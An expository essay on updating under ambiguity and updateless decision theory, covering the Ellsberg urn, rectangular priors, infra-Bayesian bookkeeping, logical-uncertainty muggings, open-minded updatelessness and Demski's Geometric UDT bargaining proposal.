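An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in a proportion the agent doesn't know. Someone draws one ball. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg argued that a reasonable person might prefer a bet that pays $1 on red to one that pays $1 on black, and yet prefer a $1 prize on "black or yellow" to the same prize on "red or yellow". Both times, the person picks the bet whose chance of winning they know. No single prior fits both choices. The first requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires the opposite, since yellow wins either way.

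Economists often represent such a person with a set of priors. Here each prior gives red a probability of 1/3, black some probability b between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the remaining 2/3 − b. The person ranks bets by their lowest expected value over the set, a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989.

| Bet that wins $1 on | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
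| black | b | 0 |
| red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

### The report and the reversal

Suppose the agent already holds a ticket that pays $1 if the ball is yellow. Someone looks at the ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent may bet on red or on black, again for $1. Before the report, planning to bet on black amounts to betting on "black or yellow", which is worth 2/3, while planning to bet on red amounts to betting on "red or yellow", which is worth 1/3. The agent therefore plans to bet on black.

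The report is "not yellow", and the agent conditionalizes every prior in its set. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which is 1 if the urn has no black balls and 1/3 if it has no yellow ones. In the worst case, red is now worth 1/3 and black is worth 0, so the agent chooses red. It could have predicted this change of mind, because the report "yellow" would have left it no decision to make.

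The reversal doesn't depend on such extreme priors. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, obtain it for an agent that is sure the probability of black lies between 1/6 and 1/2. Before the report, this agent values "black or yellow" at 2/3 and "red or yellow" at 1/2, but afterwards it values red at 2/5 and black at 1/3. Letting the agent toss a coin doesn't remove the conflict either. In the original case, choosing a colour by a fair coin wins half the time after "not yellow", whatever the urn contains, so the agent prefers the coin to either colour. Before the report, however, it valued the plan of tossing the coin at only 1/2, compared with 2/3 for the plan of choosing black.

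If the agent can only choose red or black and can't commit itself, it would pay up to 1/3 of a dollar not to hear the report.

### Where the single-prior argument fails

With a single prior, conditionalizing would not have overturned the plan, because the plan's value splits into a separate piece for each report. For any particular b, it still splits:

choose black: b + (2/3 − b)

choose red: 1/3 + (2/3 − b)

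The first piece comes from the report "not yellow" and the second from "yellow". But the agent then takes the minimum over b, and the minimum of a sum need not equal the sum of the minimums. If the agent chooses black, the first piece is smallest when the urn has no black balls and the second when it has no yellow ones, but no urn can lack both. The agent liked the plan because fewer black balls would mean more yellow ones. Conditionalizing on "not yellow" removes the second piece and therefore this protection.

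Before dividing by the probability of the report, the pieces for "not yellow" are 1/3 for red and b for black, with minimums across the priors of 1/3 and 0. So the division isn't responsible, although the probability of the report now differs from prior to prior.

Grünwald and Halpern explain such reversals by imagining a bookie who picks the worst prior for the agent. If he has to pick it before the observation, the agent should follow its original plan, both before and after observing. If he can pick it afterwards, the agent should conditionalize. The observation then informs the bookie too, and he may gain more from it than the agent does. The contents of the urn don't change after the draw, which seems to favour the first game. But usually there is no bookie, and an agent that wants to prepare for the worst has to decide whether to consider the worst prior as judged before the observation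 or after it.

In one of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, an agent knows that a quantity Y equals 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise equals 0. It will see a signal, but knows nothing about how the signal relates to Y. Beforehand, the plan with the smallest worst-case chance of error is to ignore the signal and guess 1, which is wrong a third of the time. Once the agent conditionalizes on either signal, the probability that Y is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, so it guesses at random and is wrong half the time.

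### Enlarging the set of priors

Epstein and Schneider respond by requiring the set of priors to be "rectangular". A set is rectangular if combining one prior's probabilities for what the report will be with other priors' probabilities for the colour given each report always yields a prior in the set. The agent can then find the worst case for each report separately, and conditionalizing every prior never leads it to change its plan.

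The original set of priors for the urn isn't rectangular. The prior with no yellow balls makes the report "not yellow" certain, and the prior with no black balls makes red certain given that report. Using the first prior for the report and the second for the color given the report makes red certain, but every prior in the set gives red a probability of 1/3. In the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one, the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1. Under this larger set, "black or yellow" is worth 0 and "red or yellow" is worth 1/3, so the agent plans to choose red and later does so.

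Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that, to be consistent in this way, the agent must give up the preference that motivated the original set. The new set also seems to conflict with the fact that 30 of the 90 balls are red. Epstein and Schneider reply that the set of priors representing an agent's preferences differs from the set of probability laws it considers possible, because the priors also reflect how the agent reasons about its later choices. The agent can thus be sure that red has a probability of 1/3 while evaluating bets with a set in which red might have a probability of 1.

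In other problems, requiring a rectangular set adds no priors. Epstein and Schneider describe a quantity that goes up or down by one at each step, where the agent knows only that the probability of going up lies in a certain interval. If that interval is the same at every step whatever has happened before, combining any probabilities for one step with any for the next gives a prior the agent already considers possible. Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn. If the agent learned whether the ball was red instead of whether it was yellow, the original set would already be rectangular.

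Later work suggests that such restrictions also apply to other models of ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) reports a similar condition for agents that take a cautious average over the priors instead of the minimum. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) studies agents that value plans by working backwards from later values. Under the standard assumption that better outcomes make a plan better, these agents must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion, which roughly means that adding the same amount of utility to every outcome doesn't change how wary they are of unknown odds.

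### Updating to suit the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, leave the original set of priors unchanged and change how the agent updates it. After the report, the agent conditionalizes only some of its priors and drops the rest. Which priors it conditionalizes depends on what it had planned and what else it could have done.

An agent with the ticket on yellow planned to choose black, so it drops every prior on which red is more probable than black. Its posteriors for red then run from 1/3 to 1/2, which makes black worth 1/2 and red worth 1/3, so it still chooses black. An agent without the ticket planned to choose red, since red alone is worth 1/3 and black alone is worth 0. It drops the priors on which black is more probable than red. Its posteriors for red then run from 1/2 to 1, so it still chooses red.

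Both could also do so by keeping only the prior under which red and black are equally probable. Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding a third option, a hedge, which in this urn could pay 60 cents if the ball is either red or black. Beforehand, the hedge doesn't change either plan, since it is worth 0.2 without the ticket on yellow and 0.6 with it. After the report, the agent without the ticket will stick with red only if all its posteriors for red are at least 0.6. The agent with the ticket will stick with black only if all its posteriors for black are at least 0.6, so none of its posteriors for red can exceed 0.4. Two agents with the same priors and evidence must therefore adopt sets of posteriors that don't overlap, only because one of them holds a ticket that the report has made worthless.

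*Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) provides algorithms for applying these rules. But the rules guarantee only that the best plan will still look best after updating. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that a rule that returns a set of posteriors can't always preserve the agent's ranking of the other options.

### A measure and a constant

The agent has to keep more than posteriors to preserve the whole ranking, as it does in infra-Bayesianism. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes this as a theory of reinforcement learning, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, for settings where the true probability distribution may not be among the agent's hypotheses.

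In this theory, which dates from 2020, the agent's state is a set of pairs (m, c). The first part, m, is a measure, which gives each possibility a weight of zero or more. The weights don't have to add up to 1. The second part, c, is a constant. If a bet f pays f(w) in possibility w, with payoffs between 0 and 1, its value is

V(f) = min over (m, c) of [Σ_w m(w) · f(w) + c].

A set of priors is the special case in which the weights in each measure add up to 1 and every constant is 0.

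Now suppose the agent learns that the truth lies in a set L. Let g(w) be what its plan would have paid in each possibility w outside L. The agent replaces every pair as follows:

(m, c) → (m restricted to L, c + Σ_{w not in L} m(w) · g(w)).

The excluded possibilities disappear from the measure, but the constant includes the value that the plan secured in them. The agent then rescales its state so that winning nothing in L is worth 0 and winning 1 throughout L is worth 1. It subtracts the old value of winning nothing in L from every constant, then divides every measure and constant by the difference between the two old values. This fails if the difference is zero, just as conditionalization fails for an observation of probability zero.

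In the urn example, L contains red and black, and the ticket makes g(yellow) equal to 1. Each prior becomes a pair with weight 1/3 on red, weight b on black and a constant of 2/3 − b. Three of these pairs are enough to show the result:

| b | Weight on red | Weight on black | Constant | Value of choosing red | Value of choosing black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
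| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The worst case is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, as before the report. Rescaling changes nothing here, because winning nothing in L was already worth 0 and winning $1 throughout L was already worth 1. In general, a bet's new value is the old value of the complete plan that includes it, rescaled the same way for every bet, so the ranking can't change.

An agent with a single prior has only one pair. The constant in that pair adds the same amount to the value of every bet, so the rescaling removes it and divides the weights by the probability of L, which is conditionalization. The constants matter in the urn because they differ between priors.

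The same bookkeeping works for counterfactual mugging, except that each policy needs its own constant, because the payoff in the excluded branch depends on whether the agent pays after heads. After heads, the weight on heads is 0.5. The constant is 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 if the policy is to pay, and 0 if it is to refuse. Before rescaling, paying is worth 0.5 × −$100 + $5,000 = $4,950, as it was before the toss.

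### What the state says about the ball

An agent that keeps the full list of pairs can still recover its ordinary posteriors by dividing each measure by its total weight, which in the table gives red probabilities of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. But the agent doesn't need the full list to choose between bets. Kosoy and Appel count two lists as the same state if they give every bet the same value. By that standard the last row of the table is enough, since it is the worst case for every bet with payoffs between 0 and 1. That row looks like an ordinary posterior of 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black. Those would be the right probabilities if the urn had no yellow balls, which the agent has no reason to believe.

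With a smaller ticket, the agent needs the constants to reproduce its original ranking, because no posterior or set of posteriors could do so. Suppose the ticket pays 50 cents on yellow, so the constants are (2/3 − b)/2. Before rescaling, a bet that wins nothing is worth 0, because there may be no yellow balls. A bet that wins 50 cents on black is worth 1/3, because black and yellow now pay the same. A bet that wins $1 on black is also worth 1/3, because there may be no black balls. An agent that ranked bets by a set of posteriors would value the $1 bet at exactly twice the 50-cent bet. It could rank the two equally only if both were worth nothing, but the original ranking puts both above the bet that wins nothing.

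The agent can therefore revise its state after every observation and still carry out its ex ante plan, without going back to its original priors each time it chooses. Two successive updates have the same effect as one update on all the evidence, provided that the agent keeps track of what its plan would have paid in the possibilities it has excluded.

However, an observer would find it hard to learn the agent's opinion of the ball from its bets. In counterfactual mugging, side bets that no predictor took into account revealed the posterior. The urn example has no predictor, but a side bet can still hedge what the agent already holds. Suppose that after "not yellow" someone offers the agent a ticket that pays $1 on black, and the agent has no other bet on red or black. It will pay up to 67 cents if it holds the $1 ticket on yellow and nothing if it doesn't, even though its evidence about the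 ball is the same in both cases.

### A ticket that can no longer win

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to this dependence. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), they describe an agent that can first pay a fee to improve its payoff on yellow. It then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if not, chooses a colour. By then the fee can't affect any remaining payoff. Yet a consistent agent with Ellsberg's preferences will choose black if it paid the fee and red if it didn't. Its choice therefore depends on a sunk cost, which economics students are taught to ignore. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also hold that beliefs should change only in response to facts, whereas Hanany and Klibanoff's agents revise theirs according to their plans.

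In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that a theory can combine any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and complete freedom in how agents respond to ambiguity, but not all three. Consequentialism is his name for the principle behind the objection, that a choice should depend only on the uncertainty and payoffs that remain. If someone has deliberately given it up, then letting earlier choices affect later beliefs is "precisely what she is supposed to do". Siniscalchi prefers to give up dynamic consistency. His agent foresees that it will choose red after the report and plans around this, which may mean refusing free information. He sees this as a reasonable trade between the value of information and the value of commitment. Hill (2020) argues that the conflict is not real because standard treatments have formalized dynamic consistency wrongly.

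The objection is in one way stronger here than in counterfactual mugging, where being willing to pay on heads earns the agent a prize on tails. Choosing black after "not yellow" earns nothing extra if the ball is yellow. It only protects the agent against not knowing what the urn contains, and the ticket that made black a good hedge has already lost.

Following the plan can also look strange when nothing was at stake on yellow. Suppose an agent without the ticket has bet on red and hears "not yellow", and someone offers it 99 cents for the bet. Before the report, planning to sell was worth 0.99 × 1/3 = 0.33 in the worst case, slightly less than the 1/3 for keeping the bet. An agent that follows its plan therefore refuses the 99 cents, although the chance of red may now be only one in three. Both worst cases come from the urn with no black balls, where "not yellow" is unlikely but guarantees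 that the ball is red. An agent that conditionalized every prior would value the bet at 1/3 and sell.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein would avoid all these difficulties by rejecting Ellsberg's preferences. They suggest that people choose this way out of a habit that helps when an opponent can manipulate the odds, and misapply it to an urn that nobody is manipulating. An agent with a single prior that gives each colour a probability of 1/3 is indifferent between red and black both before and after the report, whether or not it holds a ticket on yellow.

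## Bets on a mathematical fact: how much the starting distribution should know

An agent with a single prior avoids the reversals in the Ellsberg urn, but it still has to decide what information that prior should include. In counterfactual mugging, the agent could simply use the probabilities it would have had just before the coin toss. Suppose Omega instead looks up the trillionth decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on learning that the digit was even. Before calculating the digit, the agent gives each parity a probability of 1/2, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as it did with the coin. The agent then calculates the digit and finds it is even.

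The digit is even in every consistent description of the world, whereas a coin that landed heads could have landed tails. Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, define logical uncertainty as uncertainty about what one's beliefs imply, and point out that probability theory normally assumes agents have none. An ordinary probability distribution gives every provable statement a probability of 1. An agent with such a prior was certain from the start that the digit is even, and never had a reason to pay. Only a reasoner who hasn't finished calculating can assign a probability of 1/2 to the digit being even. Such a reasoner's probabilities change many times as it calculates, and the updateless rule needs the probabilities from one of those stages as its prior.

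### The case for a fixed mathematical prior

Vladimir Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) argues for choosing an early starting distribution. An AI has to write a program that will face the mugging, and the AI will receive whatever the program wins. The AI can't calculate the digit of pi, but the program will be able to. Only whether the program pays matters, so writing it amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi should therefore write a program that pays. That program will still hand over the $100 after proving that the digit is even and that an odd digit is therefore logically impossible.

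Slepnev's later *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) suggests that an agent following the right theory should decline to calculate certain things and rely on a "logical prior" inherited from its creators, but should still calculate the digit if someone offers a straight bet on it. But the agent doesn't have to avoid calculating. If it can bet $1 at even odds on either parity, calculating first and backing the result wins $1 every time, while guessing wins nothing on average. It can also calculate the digit in the mugging, as long as the result doesn't affect whether it pays. The agent then uses the posterior to choose its bets but not its answer to Omega.

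Vladimir Nesov, who devised the original mugging, was not convinced that an agent should treat a mathematical fact like a coin flip. An agent that opens a box learns where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds, some with full boxes and some with empty ones, and this doesn't change the value of any complete policy. Reading a calculator may change those values, because every working calculator shows the same digit and so the agent learns something about the whole collection. Nesov didn't know how an agent should balance the old valuation against the new one, but it seemed to him that the agent in this puzzle should not pay.

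Omega's prediction is also harder to define. If the digit is odd, Omega has to predict what the agent would do in an impossible situation, after verifying that the digit is even. One commenter concluded that the problem has no definite answer. Slepnev endorsed a solution that compares the lengths of proofs. A false statement implies everything, so when the digit is odd, one can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". Omega would believe whichever has the shorter proof. This works when the agent's behaviour is easier to establish than the digit's parity. Another commenter asked why an agent should lose the prize merely because the parity had a short proof.

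### Why there is no natural stopping point

In the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski wrote that we want an agent to be updateless enough to pay, but not so ignorant of the problem that it does "some random thing", and that there is no clear line between the two. In his example, a mugging depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime, and it is unclear how many facts about primes the agent should use.

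Suppose the number has 100 digits, and Omega asks for $100 if it is composite and awards the $10,000 if it is prime. Paying is then best if the probability that the number is prime is above 1/101, or about 0.99%. Each row of the table adds a fact to those above it.

| What the agent takes into account | Probability of a prime | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| The number is either prime or composite | 50% | Pay |
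| How common primes are among 100-digit numbers | 0.43% | Refuse |
| The number is odd | 0.87% | Refuse |
| The number is not divisible by 3 | 1.30% | Pay |
| The number is divisible by 7 | 0% | Refuse |

The first agent pays because it doesn't know an elementary fact about primes, and the last refuses because it has settled the question. The recommendation changes three times between the first row and the last, so even an agent that wants to stop "somewhere in the middle" needs a reason to prefer one row to the next.

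Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) makes the choice of a stopping point an explicit part of an algorithm. It uses a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent first runs the inductor for a short time, f(n), and uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's later state, at time n, and returns an act. The later probabilities are the agent's considered opinion, but in the decision they are only an input, like the colours of the balls already drawn in the urn example. For a straight bet on the digit, the agent chooses a policy of backing whichever parity is more probable at time n. For the mugging, it chooses a policy of paying regardless of the later probabilities, provided that the digit was too hard to calculate by time f(n).

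If the digit was easy enough to calculate by then, the agent refuses to pay. Making f(n) grow more slowly makes the agent pay on easier digits too, but a less informed inductor then chooses the policy, so the agent takes longer to start behaving reasonably. Demski considers this a real trade-off, because accepting muggings on easier digits means accepting "crazier possibilities". He calls the method a dirty trick because it offers no guidance on how to choose f. A commenter suggested using an even earlier inductor to decide how to use the early one. That may help in particular cases, but the least informed inductor then makes the first and most influential choice.

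In the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Slepnev tried to avoid probabilities. In his version, the agent can search only short proofs, while Omega can search medium-length proofs, which are enough to simulate the agent. Determining the digit takes a long proof. If the digit is odd, Omega pays when it finds a medium-length proof that the agent pays if the digit is even. For each act, the agent looks for a short proof of what it would receive in the even case and in the odd case. It adds the two amounts and performs the act with the highest total.

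1. A short proof shows that paying brings −$100 if the digit is even and $10,000 if it is odd, a total of $9,900.
2. Refusing could bring more only if Omega also rewarded an agent that refuses. That would require a medium-length proof that the agent pays if the digit is even.
3. But if the agent refuses, Omega can prove this by simulating it. The two proofs together would give a medium-length proof that the digit is not even.
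4. By assumption, no such proof exists. The agent therefore pays.

The problem, Slepnev then explained, is that the agent doesn't know the digit is hard to determine. We know this only because we stipulated it. As far as the agent can tell, there may be a medium-length proof that the digit is odd, in which case Omega would reward every agent, including those that refuse. Ruling out such a proof would be at least as hard as proving that medium-length proofs never lead to a contradiction, which short proofs can't do. The agent pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused.

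Demski replied that an agent with probabilities could guess that the digit is hard to calculate, either from experience or from assumptions like those behind cryptography. Slepnev agreed that this might work. The agent could spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a successor program, which would calculate the digit for a straight bet but pay in the mugging. Demski answered that beliefs formed in so short a time may be very poor, which brought them back to the problem of choosing f.

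Another commenter thought the agent should consider its uncertainty about how Omega chose the mathematical fact, rather than about the fact itself. Suppose Omega says that it would have paid you $100 if the second prime number were 4, but only if you would otherwise have given it $1. You can know that the second prime is 3 and still wonder why Omega picked that question. Demski objected to adopting Omega's ignorance as the standard, since the agent would then give up $10 for the sake of a world it had always thought incredibly unlikely, just because Omega had thought it likely. The commenter stopped defending payment in the second-prime case, but pointed out that Omega might search for complicated false statements. An agent should then refuse, even if it is unsure of each statement in advance. How Omega chooses does matter. If it picks a position in pi at random, the agent can be uncertain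 which position it will pick, and the mugging is much like one with an ordinary coin. If the digit is fixed, the agent is uncertain only about the mathematics.

### When the prior is wrong

An updateless agent can correct some bad priors by experience. Suppose Omega repeats the original mugging every day with a new toss of the same coin, and the agent's prior gives equal chances to the coin being fair and to its having two heads. If the first n tosses land heads and the next one does too, whether the agent should pay depends on two branches that share the first n tosses and differ in the next. The prior probability of n heads followed by tails, divided by the prior probability of n heads, is 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2). This is 1/4 before the first toss, 1/66 after five heads and 1/130 after six. The agent pays only while this fraction is above 1/101, so it pays the first six times and refuses from the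 seventh. An updateful agent would have the same credence in tails just before each toss. The updateless agent learns about the coin in the usual way because both branches include the earlier tosses.

It can't learn this way if its policy also affects a branch that the evidence rules out. Demski, in his 2024 defence of open-minded updatelessness, describes an agent whose prior gives it a 50% chance of finding itself in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour and richly reward an agent with an updateful policy. Suppose they give $20,000 to an agent that would refuse Omega on Earth. The agent finds itself on Earth, Omega tosses a fair coin, and it lands heads.

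Paying: 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475

Refusing: 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000

The agent refuses. Its posterior is accurate, since it is certain that it is on Earth, and it would pay 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is on Earth (assuming that the lizards ignore the purchase). But its answer to Omega depends on lizards that it knows it will never meet. If its prior had given the lizards only one chance in a million, refusing would have been worth two cents and it would have paid. Even a world with a small prior probability can change the decision, though, if the reward there is large enough. If the lizards' reward were $10 million, one chance in 2,000 would still make the agent refuse.

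Demski thinks the problem is serious because an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, and a broad prior contains many strange worlds. One commenter replied that worlds that reward an act may be balanced by worlds that penalize it. Demski admitted he had overstated his case, but doubted that everything would cancel out. Another commenter objected that a conventional Bayesian agent might go without apples all its life because its prior favoured a god who rewards this after death. Demski agreed, but held that an updateless agent faces both problems, and that the lizards are harder to deal with. A conventional agent can dismiss the lizards as soon as it sees that it is on Earth.

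A defender of updateless theories can say that the agent took a gamble that was good according to its prior, and lost. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that the agent should trust its prior. We accept this assumption without noticing in counterfactual mugging because the problem stipulates that the coin is fair.

### Which information should an act depend on?

Soto objects to updateless theories on the grounds that no rule independent of an agent's beliefs determines which information its later acts should use. An agent with a poor prior may therefore misjudge when to stop following it. In the game of Chicken discussed earlier, a driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other goes straight, and −10 for a crash. Suppose each driver assigns a probability of 0.9 to the other being someone who responds to his policy. Going straight no matter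 what then seems to be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, which is better than −1, so both drivers adopt this policy and crash.

More thought might have corrected the drivers' estimates. But a driver who thinks about his opponent might also conclude that the opponent has already committed to going straight, which would make swerving look best. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit before thinking further. This is known as the commitment races problem. Soto worries that agents will fix their policies early, when their priors are at their worst.

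One commenter answered that an agent can repair any negative value of information: if it calculates that it would do worse after learning something, it can bind its later self to act as though it had not learned it. Soto replied that the agent must use its prior to make this repair, and may get it wrong. The commenter also proposed discouraging drivers who commit to going straight. If you go straight against such a driver with probability r, he gets (1 − r) − 10r = 1 − 11r on average. He could average 0 by agreeing to let a coin decide who swerves, so he will regret his commitment if r is above 1/11. Soto shared the intuition, but saw no guarantee that the other driver would accept this standard of fairness instead of punishing people who hold it.

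A third proposal was to update on every calculation but on no observation. An agent that did this would never have a reason to avoid thinking, but it would refuse to pay in the pi mugging. The proposal's author accepted this because such muggings seemed unlikely to be common. Citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, Soto questioned whether calculations and observations are sharply distinct, and added that other agents might still exploit an agent that updates on mathematics. The commenter did not see a problem with an agent updating on its internal computations while keeping a fixed prior over universes.

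The third reply comes closest to providing a stopping point. The agent ranks policies using its posterior for mathematics and its prior for everything else, and we can say in advance which muggings it will refuse. But this approach doesn't help with the lizards, because their absence from Earth is an empirical matter. Soto's point holds against any attempt to choose the right information for every possible prior. It leaves open the possibility that some prior would work well in our world, and Soto allows that agents may find kinds of information that are usually safe to use.

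### Possibilities that the prior left out

The agent that believed in lizards had a policy for Earth, but an agent's policy may contain no instruction for a possibility the agent never considered. Conditionalization doesn't help, because a hypothesis missing from the prior has no probability to revise.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) distinguishes two responses. A closed-minded agent sticks to its plan, though this may be impossible, for instance if it discovers a rule that forbids the planned act. An open-minded agent replaces its prior with the one it should have had at the outset, judged by what it can conceive of now. It then follows whichever policy is best under the new prior, among those compatible with what it has already done. It doesn't replace its prior in response to ordinary evidence.

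Their example is another game of Chicken, in which Alice sees a predictor's move before making her own. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash. At first she considers only a normal predictor, who swerves if he foresees that she will dare whatever he does. So she plans to always dare and expects to get 0. Then the predictor dares, and it occurs to Alice that some predictors might be "crazy" and dare regardless of her policy.

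Let c be the prior probability that Alice now thinks she should have given to a crazy predictor. Always daring is worth −10c, and swerving when he dares is worth −1, so she should swerve if c is above 1/10. If she thinks both types deserved equal probability, she swerves. If she settles on c = 1/20, always daring is worth −0.5, and she keeps to her original plan.

The second case shows how little Alice's posterior affects her choice. A normal predictor would have foreseen that she would dare, and would have swerved. This one dared, so she can be certain that he is crazy and that she will lose 10 by daring. She dares anyway, because she ranks the policies using her prior of 1/20. She revises that prior when she thinks of a new type of predictor, but not when she finds out which type she is facing.

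Open-mindedness makes Alice exploitable if c is above 1/10. A normal predictor can then dare on purpose, so that she thinks of crazy predictors and swerves. She gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 against the same predictor. Macé and colleagues describe a variant that keeps the old plan whenever revising it would allow such exploitation, but prefer the version without this exception. With c = 1/2, always daring is worth −5 under the revised prior, which seems a large loss to accept in order to avoid losing 1 to a normal predictor.

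The theory also needs a way to choose the new prior. One popular idea, "reverse Bayesianism", preserves the ratios between the old probabilities. If two hypotheses had probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and a new one receives 0.2, they fall to 0.6 and 0.2. This rule doesn't determine how much probability the new hypothesis should receive. Critics also argue that thinking of a new possibility can itself be evidence for one old hypothesis over another, so the ratios should sometimes change. Macé and colleagues treat the choice of prior as an input to their theory.

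### Learning which prior to use

The entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, uses the name more broadly, for theories that allow some changes in the evaluation probabilities "without fully updating on evidence". His 2024 defence argues for such changes with a thought experiment about an AI that will follow UDT. Its designers want it to use their own prior, but they have only narrowed that prior to two candidates, P₁ and P₂. The AI will be able to find out which is correct. Suppose that P₁ is correct, and that giving each candidate half the weight would lead to a catastrophe by the standard of P₁. The designers would want the AI to learn that P₁ is correct and use it alone. Demski thinks that we too are still working out which prior we endorse, and that evidence on that question should change how we rank policies, even if evidence about a coin should not.

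Soto replied that this is still an update, and that somebody might reward or punish an agent for making it, just as for any other. Demski was willing to assume that nobody does, as long as the theory behaves sensibly when somebody does. A more familiar objection is that an agent that updates has a reason to turn itself into one that does not. In 2024 Demski answered that he knew of no theorem showing that a UDT agent would leave its own decision theory unchanged. That answer is weaker now, because *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) sketches basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT. These results concern when agents preserve their properties, though, and a badly chosen prior could still give an agent reasons to modify itself.

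In his 2026 discussion of calibrated decision problems, Demski also suggested including the prior that UDT needs in the agent's state, alongside the posterior. His reason was that the set of possibilities an agent can represent may change between decisions. In the Chicken example, Alice's state would contain a prior of 1/20 and a posterior of 1 for a crazy predictor. The posterior would be her current belief about the predictor, and she would use the prior to rank her policies. Evidence would change the posterior, while a new possibility could change both. Demski offers this as one possible solution and doesn't work out how the prior should change.

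### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* (2025), also by Demski, gives the posterior a larger role. In its main example, designers assign a probability of 1/2 each to people valuing rainbows and people valuing puppies. Their AI will find out which is true within three seconds of starting. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in the universe where it is true, the best policy is to find out what people value and make that, which is worth 95 on average. UDT recommends this policy, so an updateless agent can learn what people value.

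But suppose people who value rainbows care just as much about rainbows in the universe where people value puppies, and vice versa. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors".

| Policy | Value if people value rainbows | Value if people value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

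UDT now recommends making rainbows even when the AI has become certain that people value puppies.

Demski proposes treating the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the agent follows its updateful policy, π₀, which in this case is to make what people value. The agent chooses the policy π that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback:

Π_H (E[U | π, H] − E[U | π₀, H]),

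where H ranges over the hypotheses. As a commenter noticed, we have to exclude policies that make any hypothesis worse off, since two losses would multiply to a positive number. Here, more rainbows always mean fewer puppies, so no policy improves on the fallback for both hypotheses, and the AI makes what people value.

Demski uses Nash's method of bargaining here, which selects a policy that UDT would also recommend for some prior. He calls this prior "fair" to distinguish it from the "honest" prior, which represents the agent's initial credences. In the example, the fair prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19, or about 47%, which makes all three policies in the table worth the same.

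How far the agent departs from ordinary updateless behaviour depends on how it divides the possible worlds into hypotheses. In counterfactual mugging, if heads and tails belong to the same hypothesis, only their average counts, and the agent pays. If they are separate hypotheses, the agent falls back on refusing, because paying would lose $100 under the heads hypothesis. But suppose Omega makes a second offer on the same toss with the sides reversed, asking for $100 on tails and giving $10,000 on heads to agents that would have paid on tails. An agent that accepts both offers gains $9,900 however the coin lands. This is better than refusing under both hypotheses, so the agent pays when Omega asks, whereas an ordinary updateful agent would still refuse.

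The posterior determines the fallback, which sets a guaranteed minimum for each hypothesis. The policy can then improve on that minimum by trading across branches that the agent's evidence has excluded. The result depends heavily on the fallback, as an earlier calculation by Demski shows. An agent starts with $500, and Omega tosses a coin once and, if it lands heads, asks the agent for $100 five times. If the fallback is to end up with nothing in either branch, the product of the final amounts in the two branches is largest when the agent agrees twice, since $300 × $20,500 is slightly more than $200 × $30,500. If the fallback is to refuse and keep the $500, the agent never agrees, because any payment would leave less than $500 in the heads branch.

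The fallback also limits how well this method handles the lizards. If Earth and Lizard World are separate hypotheses, the method protects an agent on Earth from lizards that would reward it for burning its savings. But it doesn't help when the lizards reward refusing Omega, because the updateful policy already refuses and paying would cost the lizard hypothesis $20,000. Demski also notes that if two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences, no policy can benefit both, so the product is never positive and the agent is indifferent between the fallback and changes that would benefit every other hypothesis. He suggests looking for policies that are good for a large enough coalition of hypotheses rather than all of them.

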